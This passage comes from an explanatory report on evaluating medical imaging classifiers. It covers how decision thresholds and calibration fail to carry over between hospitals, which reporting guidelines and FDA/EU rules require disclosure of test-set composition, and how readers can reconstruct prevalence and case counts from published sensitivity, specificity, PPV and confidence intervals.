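| ViT-B/16, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | Stanford | 0.495 | 0.700 |
| ViT-B/16, scarring (fibrosis) | Hanoi | 0.202 | 0.447 |

DenseNet-121 detected only 1 of the 121 oedema cases in the Stanford images, although its AUC for oedema there was above 0.82. Oedema was much more common in the Stanford images than in the NIH images (17% against 2%), but a change in prevalence alone would have left sensitivity near the NIH figure of 0.424. The model's scores for diseased patients must therefore have differed between the sites. The two sites took their X-rays differently and also labelled them differently. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports,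 while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford images.

Other locked thresholds have failed in the same way. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a chest X-ray system had an AUC of 0.983 for atelectasis across 13 Thai hospitals, but found only 67% of the 118 cases. *Cyst-X* (2025), which assesses the risk of pancreatic cysts from MRI scans, set a threshold to give at least 90% specificity at six centres. At a seventh centre, specificity was 92.4%, so a hospital that checked only the rate of false alarms would have thought the threshold worked. But sensitivity was 12.5%, and the published percentages are consistent with finding 2 of 16 positive cases.

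### A new threshold for every test set

Zech and colleagues did the opposite in their pneumonia study. For each test set, they chose a new threshold at which the network found at least 95% of the pneumonia cases and then measured specificity.

| Training data | Specificity at Mount Sinai | Specificity at NIH | Specificity in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.432 | 0.175 | 0.090 |
| NIH | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.182 |
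| Both | 0.451 | 0.234 | 0.230 |

The network trained at Mount Sinai wrongly flagged 57% of the images without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 82% at NIH and 91% in Indiana. The Indiana figure is the least reliable because there were only 39 pneumonia images there. To find 95% of them, the network had to flag 38, so the second-lowest score among them determined the threshold. One unusual image could have changed that figure a great deal.

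These false-alarm figures assume that the hospital already knew which threshold would give 95% sensitivity. If it had installed the network with Mount Sinai's threshold, it might have had far fewer false alarms and missed far more pneumonia. The hospital couldn't have relied on the predicted probabilities either, because calibration slopes, which should be close to 1, ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH to 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

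The network trained on both hospitals shows the danger of sharing one threshold. On the pooled test set, a single threshold gave 95% sensitivity and 70.6% specificity, a higher specificity than at either hospital with its own threshold. Based on the case counts, this shared threshold must have classified at least 77% of the NIH images without pneumonia as negative, compared with 23% at NIH's own threshold. The shared threshold was therefore much higher than NIH's own and must have missed more than 5% of NIH's pneumonia cases. The pooled sensitivity barely reflects these misses because NIH supplied only 8% of the pneumonia cases.

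Researchers disagree about whether to keep a classifier's threshold fixed or reset it when testing on new data. Rafferty and Rajan kept their thresholds unchanged between chest X-ray collections, reasoning that hospitals can rarely recalibrate them. In RARE25, Jaspers and colleagues instead used whatever threshold gave 90% sensitivity on the test images, so no team had to show that it could choose the threshold in advance. A fixed threshold better predicts how a classifier will perform at a hospital that installs it without adjusting it, while a reset threshold shows what the hospital might achieve with local labels.

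### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Choosing a threshold on the test set also makes a classifier look better than it is, because the threshold that scores best on those patients does so partly by chance. A classifier that ranks patients at random has a true balanced accuracy of 0.5 at every threshold. If its developers test it on 20 diseased and 20 healthy patients and report its balanced accuracy at the best-scoring threshold, they will report 0.59 on average. With 500 patients in each group, they will report 0.52 on average.

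Developers rarely measure this effect, but *CARE-X* (2026) did. It had chosen thresholds for chest X-ray findings on the same 1,047 images it used to report results. When it instead chose them on two thirds of the images and tested on the rest, in rotation, sensitivity for free air in the abdomen fell from 0.890 to 0.852, the largest change among four findings. *CARE-X* calls the effect negligible, but the share of missed cases of free air rose from 11% to 15%. It had to leave out a fifth finding, misplaced tubes, because only 38 images were positive, and sensitivity is likely to be most overestimated when there are few positive images.

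Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also chose and tested their thresholds on the same data, and they warn that the results need independent confirmation. Their main threshold was the lowest one with a positive predictive value (PPV) of at least 95%, meaning that at least 95% of the infections a model called treatable with a given antibiotic were treatable. For three of their models, more than 95% of all infections were treatable, so calling every infection treatable met the target. For ceftriaxone in hospital urine samples, 86% were treatable. At a hospital where only 75% were, the same threshold would give a PPV of about 90% even if nothing else changed, roughly doubling the share of "treatable" results that are wrong.

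The safeguard is to fix everything before the test. In *AdaptAD*, Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) locked their Alzheimer's model with cryptographic hashes, then tested it once on 993 people from another study. They cite a review that found choosing models on test data had inflated many earlier results in this field.

### Confidence and triage after a move

Recalibrating on the original hospital's data does not make predicted probabilities carry over to another hospital. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on Stanford X-rays to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. They adjusted the probabilities by temperature scaling on 202 Stanford images, then tested the networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. Calibration error hardly changed, and average confidence in wrong answers rose for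 both networks on both conditions, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764.

The rise in all four is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers had used the Stanford images to choose numbers below 1 by which to divide the log-odds. Dividing by such numbers pushes every probability further from 0.5, whether the answer is right or wrong. More importantly, the adjustment did not make up for this by consistently improving calibration at the new site.

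A classifier's scores can still help compare cases after it moves to a new site. In Hanoi, 57% of the findings flagged by Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 were false alarms, but this fell to 42% among the half with scores furthest above the threshold. Heat maps of the image regions behind each decision added no useful information beyond the scores.

Correcting for prevalence can itself be dangerous when a program decides which patients a doctor will not see. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts death from lung cancer within two years. The researchers applied the model, which had been trained on one group of patients, to 123 others, of whom 28 (23%) died. Their triage rule lists the plausible outcomes for each patient and releases a patient without review only if survival is the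 only outcome listed. They set the rule so that the list should include the true outcome for 90% of patients.

The correction cut the share of patients the rule sent to a doctor from 100% to 42.5%, but the corrected rule also released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The share of lists that included the true outcome fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. This overall share can stay high even when the rule fails many of the patients who die, because they make up only 23% of the total. A rule could be right for 90% of all patients and still be wrong for 44% of those who die.

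Setting a separate threshold for the patients who died reduced the releases among them to 1.7%, but sent 96% of all patients back to a doctor. The correction made almost no difference to a second model, based on features of the scans, so it does not always cause harm. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 28 patients died, but anyone who corrects a triage rule for prevalence should count the diseased patients it releases.

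### The cost in labels

The prevalence formula needs only an estimate of local prevalence, not labelled images, but an error in that estimate makes the corrected risk wrong. If the estimate is 2% and the true prevalence is 4%, the patient with the original prediction of 0.80 has a risk of 14%, not 7.5%.

Some shifts in the scores can be corrected using unlabelled images. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a mammogram classifier's threshold on one make of scanner and applied it to three others. The AUC stayed about as high, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity moved substantially. They then matched the distribution of scores on each new scanner to the original one, so that a score in the top 5% on the new scanner was converted to one in the top 5% on the original.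 This largely restored the balance and required about 250 cases without diagnoses. On the worst-affected scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 rose from 0.295 to 0.651.

This method assumes that the two groups of patients have similar disease. In these data sets, between 1.8% and 2.5% of the images showed cancer, so the assumption was reasonable. If one hospital had five times as much cancer as the other, matching the distributions would lower the scores of real cancers.

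Setting a threshold for a chosen sensitivity requires labelled diseased cases, which are hard to collect when the disease is rare. If a hospital picks the threshold that detects exactly 90% of its labelled local cases, the true sensitivity could be quite different from 90%.

| Diseased cases used | People to label at 2% prevalence | Likely range of true sensitivity (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 68% to 97% |
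| 100 | 5,000 | 82% to 94% |
| 500 | 25,000 | 87% to 92% |

Searching the archive for known cases, as for a local test, reduces this effort. Setting a threshold for a chosen specificity takes much less effort because healthy patients are plentiful, but the pancreatic cyst result shows that sensitivity can fall sharply while specificity stays stable.

The hospital also needs separate cases to check the new threshold. *TRUST* (2026), a study of AI for breast screening, chose its threshold on 20% of the data from a new site and tested it on the other 80%. When there are few cases, splitting them this way leaves too few either to set the threshold or to test it. Li and colleagues had to divide their 123 patients into three groups, to correct for prevalence, set the thresholds and test the result. Their separate threshold for patients who died needed at least nine deaths to work, but the 31 patients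 set aside for it included about seven on average. They calculate that 55 patients would give a 90% chance of including enough deaths.

For a common condition, a few hundred local labels are worth collecting to avoid a sensitivity of 0.008. For a rare condition, a hospital may have to start with the prevalence formula and unlabelled images, and have doctors keep reviewing the cases that the classifier clears until enough diagnoses accumulate. It may also have to repeat the work. When Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a software update that sharpened a scanner's images, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed immediately, even though the hospital, patients and classifier stayed the same.

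## What guidelines and regulators ask authors to disclose

A hospital needs to know who was in the test set to correct a published PPV for its own prevalence or to judge whether a threshold is likely to carry over to its own patients. It can look in the research paper and, if the classifier is on sale, in what the manufacturer and the regulator have published. Researchers have written guidelines for what papers should contain, and regulators decide what manufacturers should submit and publish.

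A reporting guideline lists the facts that authors should disclose, but it does not rate the study. A team that tests a cancer classifier on advanced tumours and healthy volunteers, and describes both groups fully, has followed the guideline even though this choice of participants inflates the reported accuracy. Reviewers use an appraisal tool to help them judge whether a study's design has biased its results. They still depend on disclosure, because they can't judge a group of patients that the authors barely describe.

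| Document | Date | Who uses it | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Authors | Diagnostic accuracy of AI |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Authors | Prediction models |
| CLAIM | 2024 update | Authors | AI in medical imaging |
| QUADAS-3 | 2026 | Reviewers | Diagnostic accuracy |
| PROBAST+AI | 2025 | Reviewers | Prediction models |

### The STARD-AI checklist

The 2015 version of STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy) applies to any study that compares a medical test with a reference standard. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the 2021 plan for an AI version, argued that much of the evidence on diagnostic algorithms had been published without AI-specific guidance, which made studies hard to judge or compare. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published the finished 40-item guideline in September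 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that maps its plans onto the guideline, counts 14 items added to the 2015 version and four revised.

The table paraphrases the items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* that bear on composition.

| Item | What authors report | What it can expose |
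|---|---|---|
| 7 | Inclusion and exclusion criteria for patients and for data, in the order applied | Dropped blurred or doubtful cases |
| 8 | How they found eligible people, such as by symptoms, earlier results or a registry | Healthy volunteers used as controls |
| 9 | Setting, location and dates | Cases and controls from different places or periods |
| 10 | Whether the series was consecutive, random or convenience | Enrichment and hand-picked cases |
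| 11 | Whether the data came from routine care, the study itself or an open repository | Recycled public images |
| 15b | How they developed the classifier, with the size of each data set | A small share of outside-site data |
| 15c | The threshold, the reason for it, and whether they fixed it in advance | A threshold chosen on the test set |
| 24 | A flow diagram of participants | Exclusions and unverified results |
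| 25 | Demographic, clinical and technical characteristics of each data set | Differences in age, illness or equipment |
| 26a | Severity among the diseased | Inflated sensitivity |
| 26b | Alternative diagnoses among the non-diseased | Inflated specificity |
| 28 | Whether the data match the distribution of the condition expected in the intended-use population | An unrealistic class ratio |
| 29 | How an outside data set differs from the others | An outside test that is too easy or too similar |
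| 30 | Classifier results tabulated against the reference standard | PPV and accuracy that hold only at the test set's prevalence |

Items 15b, 28 and 29 are new in the AI version, while the items on severity and alternative diagnoses come from 2015.

Authors can follow several of these items and still leave the distortion hidden. Item 25 covers the characteristics of each data set, but not separately for diseased and non-diseased patients. If a test set has equal numbers of 60-year-olds with COVID-19 and three-year-olds without it, a mix like that in some early studies, its average age is about 32, which looks unremarkable. The flow diagram can also combine the two groups. If it lists only "110 images of poor quality" as excluded, readers can't tell how many were diseased cases, so they can't work out how low sensitivity might have been with those cases included.

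Items 26a and 26b cover the mix of cases, but not the classifier's accuracy on each kind. Suppose 80% of the diseased cases are advanced and sensitivity is 88%. The classifier might detect 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, or 90% and 80%. In a screening programme where 30% of diseased cases are advanced, its sensitivity would be 70.5% with the first pair of rates and 83% with the second. Authors should report any analyses of how accuracy varied (item 21), but the item does not require them to do such analyses.

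Item 28 is the only item that directly addresses how the test set compares with the clinic. But it does not require authors to state the prevalence they expect in practice, so they can satisfy it by claiming that the data are representative. The organizers of RARE25 made such a claim about their enriched test set, and readers could check it only because the paper also gave the counts.

No STARD-AI item specifically calls for the number of diseased and non-diseased cases at each hospital, which readers need to judge a pooled AUC. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study, 11% of the pooled test images had the pneumonia label and 28% came from Mount Sinai. Those two figures alone would not show how well a rule could perform using only the hospital's identity. Its AUC would be 0.5 if both hospitals had the same prevalence, and about 0.90 if Mount Sinai had supplied every pneumonia case. The actual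 AUC was about 0.86, which readers can calculate only with the counts for each hospital.

### How TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM differ

TRIPOD+AI covers models that estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a condition, which includes many classifiers. It comes closer than STARD-AI to requiring a table of class counts by site. When a study has several data sources or settings, the guideline asks authors to describe each one where applicable, including its sample size and number of outcome events (the diseased cases, in a diagnostic study). It also asks them to explain any method they used to balance the classes and to report whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Readers need that information to correct predicted probabilities for a new prevalence.

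CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, is more useful than STARD-AI for detecting leakage. It has an item for the level at which authors separated the training and test sets, such as image, patient or hospital. STARD-AI has no separate item for this, so a paper could follow it and still not reveal that images of the same person were in both sets. The 2024 update of CLAIM also encourages authors to write "internal testing" instead of the ambiguous word "validation". STARD-AI still uses "validation set" alongside "training set" and "test set".

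A team may need more than one guideline. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 consensus framework, recommends TRIPOD+AI for reporting how researchers developed a model, STARD 2015 for comparing screening tests, and PROBAST or its AI version for judging bias. But STARD 2015 lacks items 28 and 29, so it would not prompt a team to compare its test set with the people it plans to screen.

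### Tools for judging bias

Reviewers have used QUADAS, a quality assessment tool for studies of diagnostic accuracy, since long before medical AI became common. The third version appeared in February 2026 and has six phases, according to the University of Bristol. Reviewers first write down the review question, then define the ideal trial that would answer it. For each study, they draw a flow diagram and pick out the accuracy estimates to assess. They then judge each estimate's risk of bias and applicability, and finish with an overall judgment.

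The ideal trial gives reviewers a specific standard to compare a test set with. To measure how well a classifier detects tuberculosis in people who come to a rural clinic with a cough, the ideal trial might enrol all such people in turn, run the classifier at a threshold fixed in advance, and test everyone's sputum for the bacterium. A study that compared known tuberculosis patients with healthy job applicants would clearly differ from this trial in whom it enrolled.

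*Quadas-3* (2026) lists among its main changes the move from judging whole studies to judging single estimates. This suits AI papers, which often report several results of very different quality. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, measured each tuberculosis model's AUC against healthy controls and again against sick ones. A reviewer interested in clinic patients could now rate the second result as more applicable than the first.

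Reviewers judge bias in four areas: the participants, the classifier (or "index test"), the target condition and the analysis. They also judge applicability in the first three, because an unbiased study may not apply to the setting under review. For example, a study of consecutive patients at a cancer centre may give an unbiased estimate of specificity for that centre, but the estimate may not hold in a screening programme, where the patients are very different.

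PROBAST+AI is a similar tool for prediction models, with questions about participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Neither tool estimates the size of a bias. In the earlier meta-analysis of ECG programs, the reviewers judged half of the studies to have a high risk of bias, but they could not use that judgment to correct the pooled sensitivity. They would have needed the numbers that the reporting guidelines ask authors to report.

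### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on test data. It is a draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI devices in the United States. The agency issued it in January 2025 and had not finalized it by October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents that the agency will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. The final version will not be binding, so companies may use another approach that satisfies the law.

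The draft covers most of the influences on accuracy discussed so far. Under the draft, companies should name the hospitals that supplied the test data and give the dates of the data. They should also report the numbers of positive and negative cases, and describe the severity and subtypes of the disease, patients' other illnesses, and the equipment used. If the data come from another country, companies should explain how disease prevalence, presentation and medical practice there compare with those in the United States. They should analyse accuracy by site, equipment and disease variables, and give confidence intervals for all results.

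The FDA generally wants test data from sites that contributed nothing to development. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Three sites can reveal a serious failure at one of them, but they give almost no basis for predicting accuracy at a fourth. In the earlier example of five hospitals, the 95% prediction interval for the AUC was plus or minus 0.14. With three hospitals that vary as much, it would be plus or minus 0.59 even if researchers knew each hospital's AUC exactly. That margin is larger than the 0.5 difference in AUC between random guessing and perfect ranking.

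The draft also warns about test sets that share a flaw with the training data, such as a ruler in every photograph of a melanoma. This problem made early COVID-19 classifiers look nearly perfect.

Some programs reject poor images before classifying the rest, which can leave difficult cases out of the accuracy figures. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to diagnose skin disease. One appears more accurate because it rejects more images as poor, including some clear pictures of difficult cases. The agency recommends reporting the share of images rejected and recalculating accuracy with every rejected image counted as an error. The earlier example of 60 doubtful cases used the same method to calculate the lower limit for sensitivity.

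Much of this information would go to the agency but might not reach the public. For the public summary, the draft lists the size and source of the data sets, the demographics of the patients and of the intended-use population, and an explanation of how the company kept the test data independent. It does not specifically list disease severity or the illnesses of the non-diseased patients. Companies may also leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The labelling, which goes to users, should contain more, including the study sites and accuracy in important subgroups.

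### Gaps in the FDA's own example

The draft ends with a sample public summary for a fictitious program that screens ECGs for "Disease X", defined as a thickened wall of the heart's main pumping chamber. The test set has 25,000 patients from five health systems, and 5,000 of them have the disease. The program's sensitivity is 84%, its specificity is 83% and its PPV is 55%. The summary includes the full two-by-two table and a breakdown by race, age, ECG machine and hospital, but it leaves out facts that a reader would need.

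For each hospital, the summary gives its share of the patients, the sensitivity and the PPV, but not the number of diseased patients or the specificity. Hospital B has the lowest PPV, at 51.4%, but readers can't tell whether the program worked worse there. If 20% of Hospital B's patients had the disease, the program's specificity there was about 80%, below the overall 83%, but if only about 17% had it, the specificity matched the overall figure.

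The study's success criteria also depend on the class ratio. One requires the lower end of the confidence interval for PPV to be at least 50%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, PPV falls below 50% when prevalence is below about 17%. The summary assumes a prevalence of 20% in the intended-use population, the same as in the test set. But every patient in the test set had an echocardiogram within 30 days after the ECG, so doctors presumably had a reason to examine their hearts. The program is meant for places where heart imaging may not be available. If only 5% of the people screened there have the disease, the PPV will be 21%.

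The comparison with an older device is also a problem. US companies often use such a comparison to show that a new device is similar enough to one already on the market. The comparison table lists a sensitivity of 87% and a PPV of 56% for the new program, but these results come from the tuning evaluation data, which the company used during development. On the test set, sensitivity was 84% and PPV was 55%. The older device's figures are 82% and 53%, so the new program still does better, but its lead in sensitivity shrinks from five points to two.

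It is also unclear whether the test hospitals are independent of the training hospitals. The training data came from "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", and the test sites are labeled A to E. Elsewhere, the draft includes an instruction for companies to refer to sites consistently. If each letter refers to the same hospital throughout, about two fifths of the test patients came from hospitals that also supplied training data. Companies are likely to copy the layout of an official example, so these omissions could spread to real summaries.

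### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets data requirements for high-risk systems. As adopted, it classes AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body as high-risk, although the requirements do not yet apply to them. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the geographical and functional setting where people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. Unlike the FDA's recommendations, these requirements are a legal duty, but they are much less specific, with no minimum number of hospitals and no list of disease characteristics to report.

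The act uses "validation data" to mean data that developers use to tune a model, a usage the FDA has asked companies to avoid. A company that sells in both markets may therefore use "validation" for tuning in one set of documents and for the final test in another.

The public may also see less of the clinical evidence in Europe. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must evaluate clinical evidence for every device but must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Many diagnostic programs are in lower classes, so a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer for details of the test set.

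### What manufacturers have disclosed

An early review covered 130 AI devices that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2020. According to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*, 93 of them (72%) had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site. Manufacturers may have tested some of these devices at several hospitals without reporting it publicly, so the figure measures disclosure better than testing. The test data were retrospective for 126 of the 130 devices. The share of approvals with a multi-site evaluation and a reported sample size did not improve over the period, even as the number of approvals rose quickly.

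The same researchers showed why the number of sites matters. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and tested them at the NIH, Stanford and a Boston hospital. The models did well on NIH patients but much worse on patients from the other two sites. A company that tested only at the NIH could have published an accurate figure that was of little use to other hospitals.

Lunde (2026) reviewed 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial and only 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups and few subgroup analyses. The studies often excluded vulnerable patients.

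The other devices may still have had a test set. Researchers seldom register retrospective studies, so a search that starts from trial registrations may miss papers about them. The two reviews also counted different things, so they can't show whether disclosure has improved since 2020. But if few devices have a published trial, buyers depend heavily on the regulator's summary and on what the manufacturer is willing to tell them.

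Research papers also omit information. For example, most of the papers that Godau and colleagues checked did not explain how the researchers turned scores into decisions. Most of the AI studies in this literature predate the final STARD-AI checklist, published in September 2025, so their omissions are evidence of what readers lacked but not of whether the new guideline works.

### Does a completed checklist inform the reader?

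Critics of checklists object that authors can tick every box without telling readers anything useful. The form makes this easy, because authors fill in where they reported an item, not what they found. In the STARD-AI checklist for a study that classifies sound recordings, one team cited the same paragraph on demographics for five items: the flow of participants, the characteristics of the data sets, severity, alternative diagnoses, and the match with the intended-use population. An editor would have to read that paragraph to find out whether it covers all five. The team left nine rows blank, including those on sample size and on analysis of errors and bias.

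Authors can also claim to have followed a guideline without having seen it. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma, Brain Metastasis*, a study of brain tumour scans, reports that its authors chose STARD-AI after consulting a library of guidelines in January 2022, and that senior authors checked adherence throughout. The final checklist appeared more than three and a half years later. The authors may have worked from the published plan or from STARD 2015, and their study may be sound, but readers can learn very little from the claim of adherence.

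Supporters can reply that a checklist makes omissions easier to notice. Without one, a reader of the sound study might not have noticed that it gave no location for a sample size calculation. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) notes evidence that guidelines can make reporting more complete, especially when researchers know them well. Teams can also use a checklist before they collect any data, as in *AUDIT-AI*. A checklist probably helps most at this stage, because a team that didn't record severity or the reasons for exclusion may be unable to recover them later.

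Another objection is that disclosure may persuade people to trust a classifier without helping them judge it. The FDA recommends model cards, short standard summaries of a device, and cites research in which the cards increased users' trust and understanding. It adds that suitable transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. That is good only if the device is worth using, and clear information about a badly chosen test set should make doctors less willing to use the classifier. A better experiment would give doctors summaries of good and bad studies and measure whether they could tell them apart. The FDA also accepts that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it.

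The objections are strongest against items that authors can answer with a page number or a general assurance. Counts are harder to misreport by accident. Journals could require a table with one row per hospital, showing how many diseased and non-diseased patients were included, how many of each were excluded, and how many of each the classifier flagged. A second table could give the same counts for each level of severity and each common alternative diagnosis. Authors already need these counts to calculate their results, so the extra work would be small. If a hospital has so few cases that the counts might identify a patient, authors could combine it with a similar hospital and say so.

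## How to reconstruct a test set from a published report

Readers can often work out how many test cases had the disease even when a paper doesn't report the number. Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and accuracy all come from the same four counts, so a few of these figures usually determine the rest.

### Prevalence from three reported figures

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives PPV from prevalence. Solved for prevalence, it becomes

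π / (1 − π) = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − Sp) / Se]

*Predicting occult lymph node metastasis in solid-predominantly invasive lung adenocarcinoma* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict from CT scans whether a small lung cancer had spread to lymph nodes that looked normal. The results table gives no case counts, but the internal figures for the model built on ResNet-18, a standard network, give odds of 3 × 0.277 / 0.832 = 1.00, or a prevalence of 50%.

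| Test set | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Prevalence from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 202 | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 50% |
| Independent 1 | 227 | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.340 | 19% |
| Independent 2 | 426 | 0.798 | 0.566 | 0.357 | 23% |

A reader who also knows the total number of patients can calculate how many had spread. A PPV printed as 0.340 could be anything from 0.3395 to 0.3405, and the other figures have similar ranges. Those ranges put the number of patients with spread in the first independent set between 42.9 and 43.2, so it must be 43. The same calculation gives exactly 101 in the internal set and 99 in the second independent set. All three numbers match the paper's table of patient characteristics.

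Half the patients in the internal set have spread because Tian and colleagues matched each patient with spread to one without it. For the independent sets, they took every eligible patient at two other hospitals. The internal PPV of 0.750 therefore applies to a class ratio that the researchers chose. If only the prevalence had changed, PPV would have been 0.41 in the first independent set and 0.48 in the second. It was 0.34 and 0.36, so the classifier also performed worse on both sets.

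Matching also changed the spectrum of patients. In the first independent set, 26% of the patients without spread had partly solid tumours, compared with 9% of those with it. In the internal set, which the researchers had matched on this feature, the figures were 13% and 16%. Specificity among ordinary patients might therefore differ from the reported figure, even at the original hospitals.

If a paper omits PPV, another figure may serve instead.

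| Reported with sensitivity and specificity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| NPV | π / (1 − π) = [(1 − NPV) / NPV] × [Sp / (1 − Se)] |
| Accuracy | π = (Sp − accuracy) / (Sp − Se) |
| F1 | PPV = F1 × Se / (2 × Se − F1), then the first formula |

Rounding affects the PPV and NPV routes differently. In her series *Tip for data extraction in meta-analysis*, Kathy Taylor gives the example of a blood test for a heart abnormality that 7 of 203 men (3.4%) had. The PPV route gives a prevalence of 3.4%, and the NPV route gives 3.2%. The printed NPV of 99.5% could have been rounded from any value between 99.45% and 99.55%, and over that range the NPV route gives a prevalence between about 2.9% and 3.5%.

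Prevalence can't be calculated precisely from accuracy when sensitivity and specificity are close, because accuracy then hardly depends on prevalence. Another version of Tian and colleagues' model had a sensitivity of 0.677, a specificity of 0.706 and an accuracy of 0.700 on the second independent set. Allowing for rounding, these figures fit any prevalence from 17% to 24%.

Results from several models on the same test set can narrow the range of possible case counts. *Deep learning algorithm for detection of acute heart failure* reports results for several models on 11,055 electrocardiograms. The figures for any one model allow a range of heart failure counts, but only 300, 301 or 302 cases fit the figures for the first three models together.

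The formula also helps when comparing studies. In the review of aortic dissection by Eggleton and colleagues, one X-ray study has a PPV of 75.0% and one ECG study 3.2%. The formula gives test-set prevalences of 26% and 0.7%. If both studies had the prevalence the review reports for emergency visits for chest pain, 1 dissection in 980, and their sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, their PPVs would be 0.8% and 0.5%.

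### Case counts from the width of a confidence interval

The earlier formula for how many cases a chosen precision requires also works in reverse. If p is the reported sensitivity and h is half the width of its 95% interval,

number of diseased cases ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

The same calculation with specificity gives the number of non-diseased cases.

Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025), in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, report a sensitivity of 84.88%, with an interval from 82.73% to 86.96%. Half the width is 0.02115, so the number of cancers is about

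3.84 × 0.8488 × 0.1512 / 0.02115² ≈ 1,102.

The reported specificity of 87.30% (85.66% to 88.94%) gives about 1,584 benign tumours. The published counts are 1,085 malignant and 1,575 benign, so both estimates are within 2%. The estimates imply a prevalence of 41%. Calculating prevalence from the F1 score instead gives 40.8%, which matches the published figure.

This prevalence is high because the test set includes only tumours that surgeons removed within 120 days of the scan. It excludes the 233 women in the full data set whose doctors monitored them by ultrasound instead. At the 10% malignancy rate found outside specialist cancer centres in the ovarian study described earlier, PPV would fall from 82% to 43%. That estimate holds only if the classifier is equally specific for the benign tumours that doctors leave alone.

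Estimating the number of cases from a narrow confidence interval requires more decimal places. In the heart failure study, the best model's sensitivity of 0.983 (0.968 to 0.997) implies about 305 cases, close to the earlier answer. Its specificity of 0.975 (0.972 to 0.978) is consistent with anywhere from 7,600 to 15,000 non-diseased recordings, because rounding could have made the interval up to a sixth wider or narrower.

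The method also fails when many cases come from the same patient. *Real-Time-Capable Detection of Glottic, Supraglottic and Hypopharyngeal Lesions Using Artificial Intelligence* tested a classifier on endoscope images of the throat. The intervals suggest about 370 malignant and 80 benign cases. But the paper reports that the classifier left 1,242 malignant lesions (6.2%) and 953 benign ones (12.7%) unclassified, so it must have classified nearly 19,000 malignant and 6,600 benign ones. Many of these are probably repeated views of the same lesions, and the intervals seem to have been calculated to account for this.

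The study's PPV of 90.2% doesn't fit those counts either. It implies a prevalence of 65%, while the counts give 74%, and rounding can't explain the difference. The developers may have calculated the PPV on a different unit, such as patients. Their PPV estimates for other settings avoid this problem because the only study results they use are sensitivity and specificity. The PPV would be 35.2% at a prevalence of 10% and 9.1% at a prevalence of 2%.

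### Outside performance from a pooled figure

Readers can solve the earlier formula for pooled sensitivity to find the outside figure. With v again as the outside share of the diseased cases,

outside sensitivity = [pooled sensitivity − (1 − v) × internal sensitivity] / v

Suppose a paper reports a pooled sensitivity of 0.90 and an internal sensitivity of 0.95, and 80% of the diseased cases are internal. The external sensitivity is then (0.90 − 0.80 × 0.95) / 0.20 = 0.70.

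If the paper omits the internal sensitivity, readers can still calculate limits on the outside sensitivity. It is lowest if the classifier found every internal case, which gives (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.50. The upper limit is 1, or 0.90 if the reader assumes that the classifier did no better on outside cases than on internal ones. The lower limit is zero if the outside share is no larger than the share of all cases that the classifier missed, here 10%, because every outside case could then be among the misses.

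Dividing by v magnifies rounding errors. With v at 20%, rounding the pooled and internal sensitivities to two decimals leaves the outside sensitivity anywhere between about 0.66 and 0.75. In the earlier example, an outside hospital supplied 10 of 200 diseased patients, pooled sensitivity was 0.91 and internal sensitivity was 0.92, so the outside sensitivity could be anything from 0.53 to 0.92. The number of detected cases must be whole, which narrows the possibilities to 6, 7 or 8 out of 10. If both sensitivities were reported to three decimals, only the true answer of 7 would fit.

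The same method works for specificity, using shares of the non-diseased cases, but not for AUC, because of the cross-site pairs.

### A table of sites and classes

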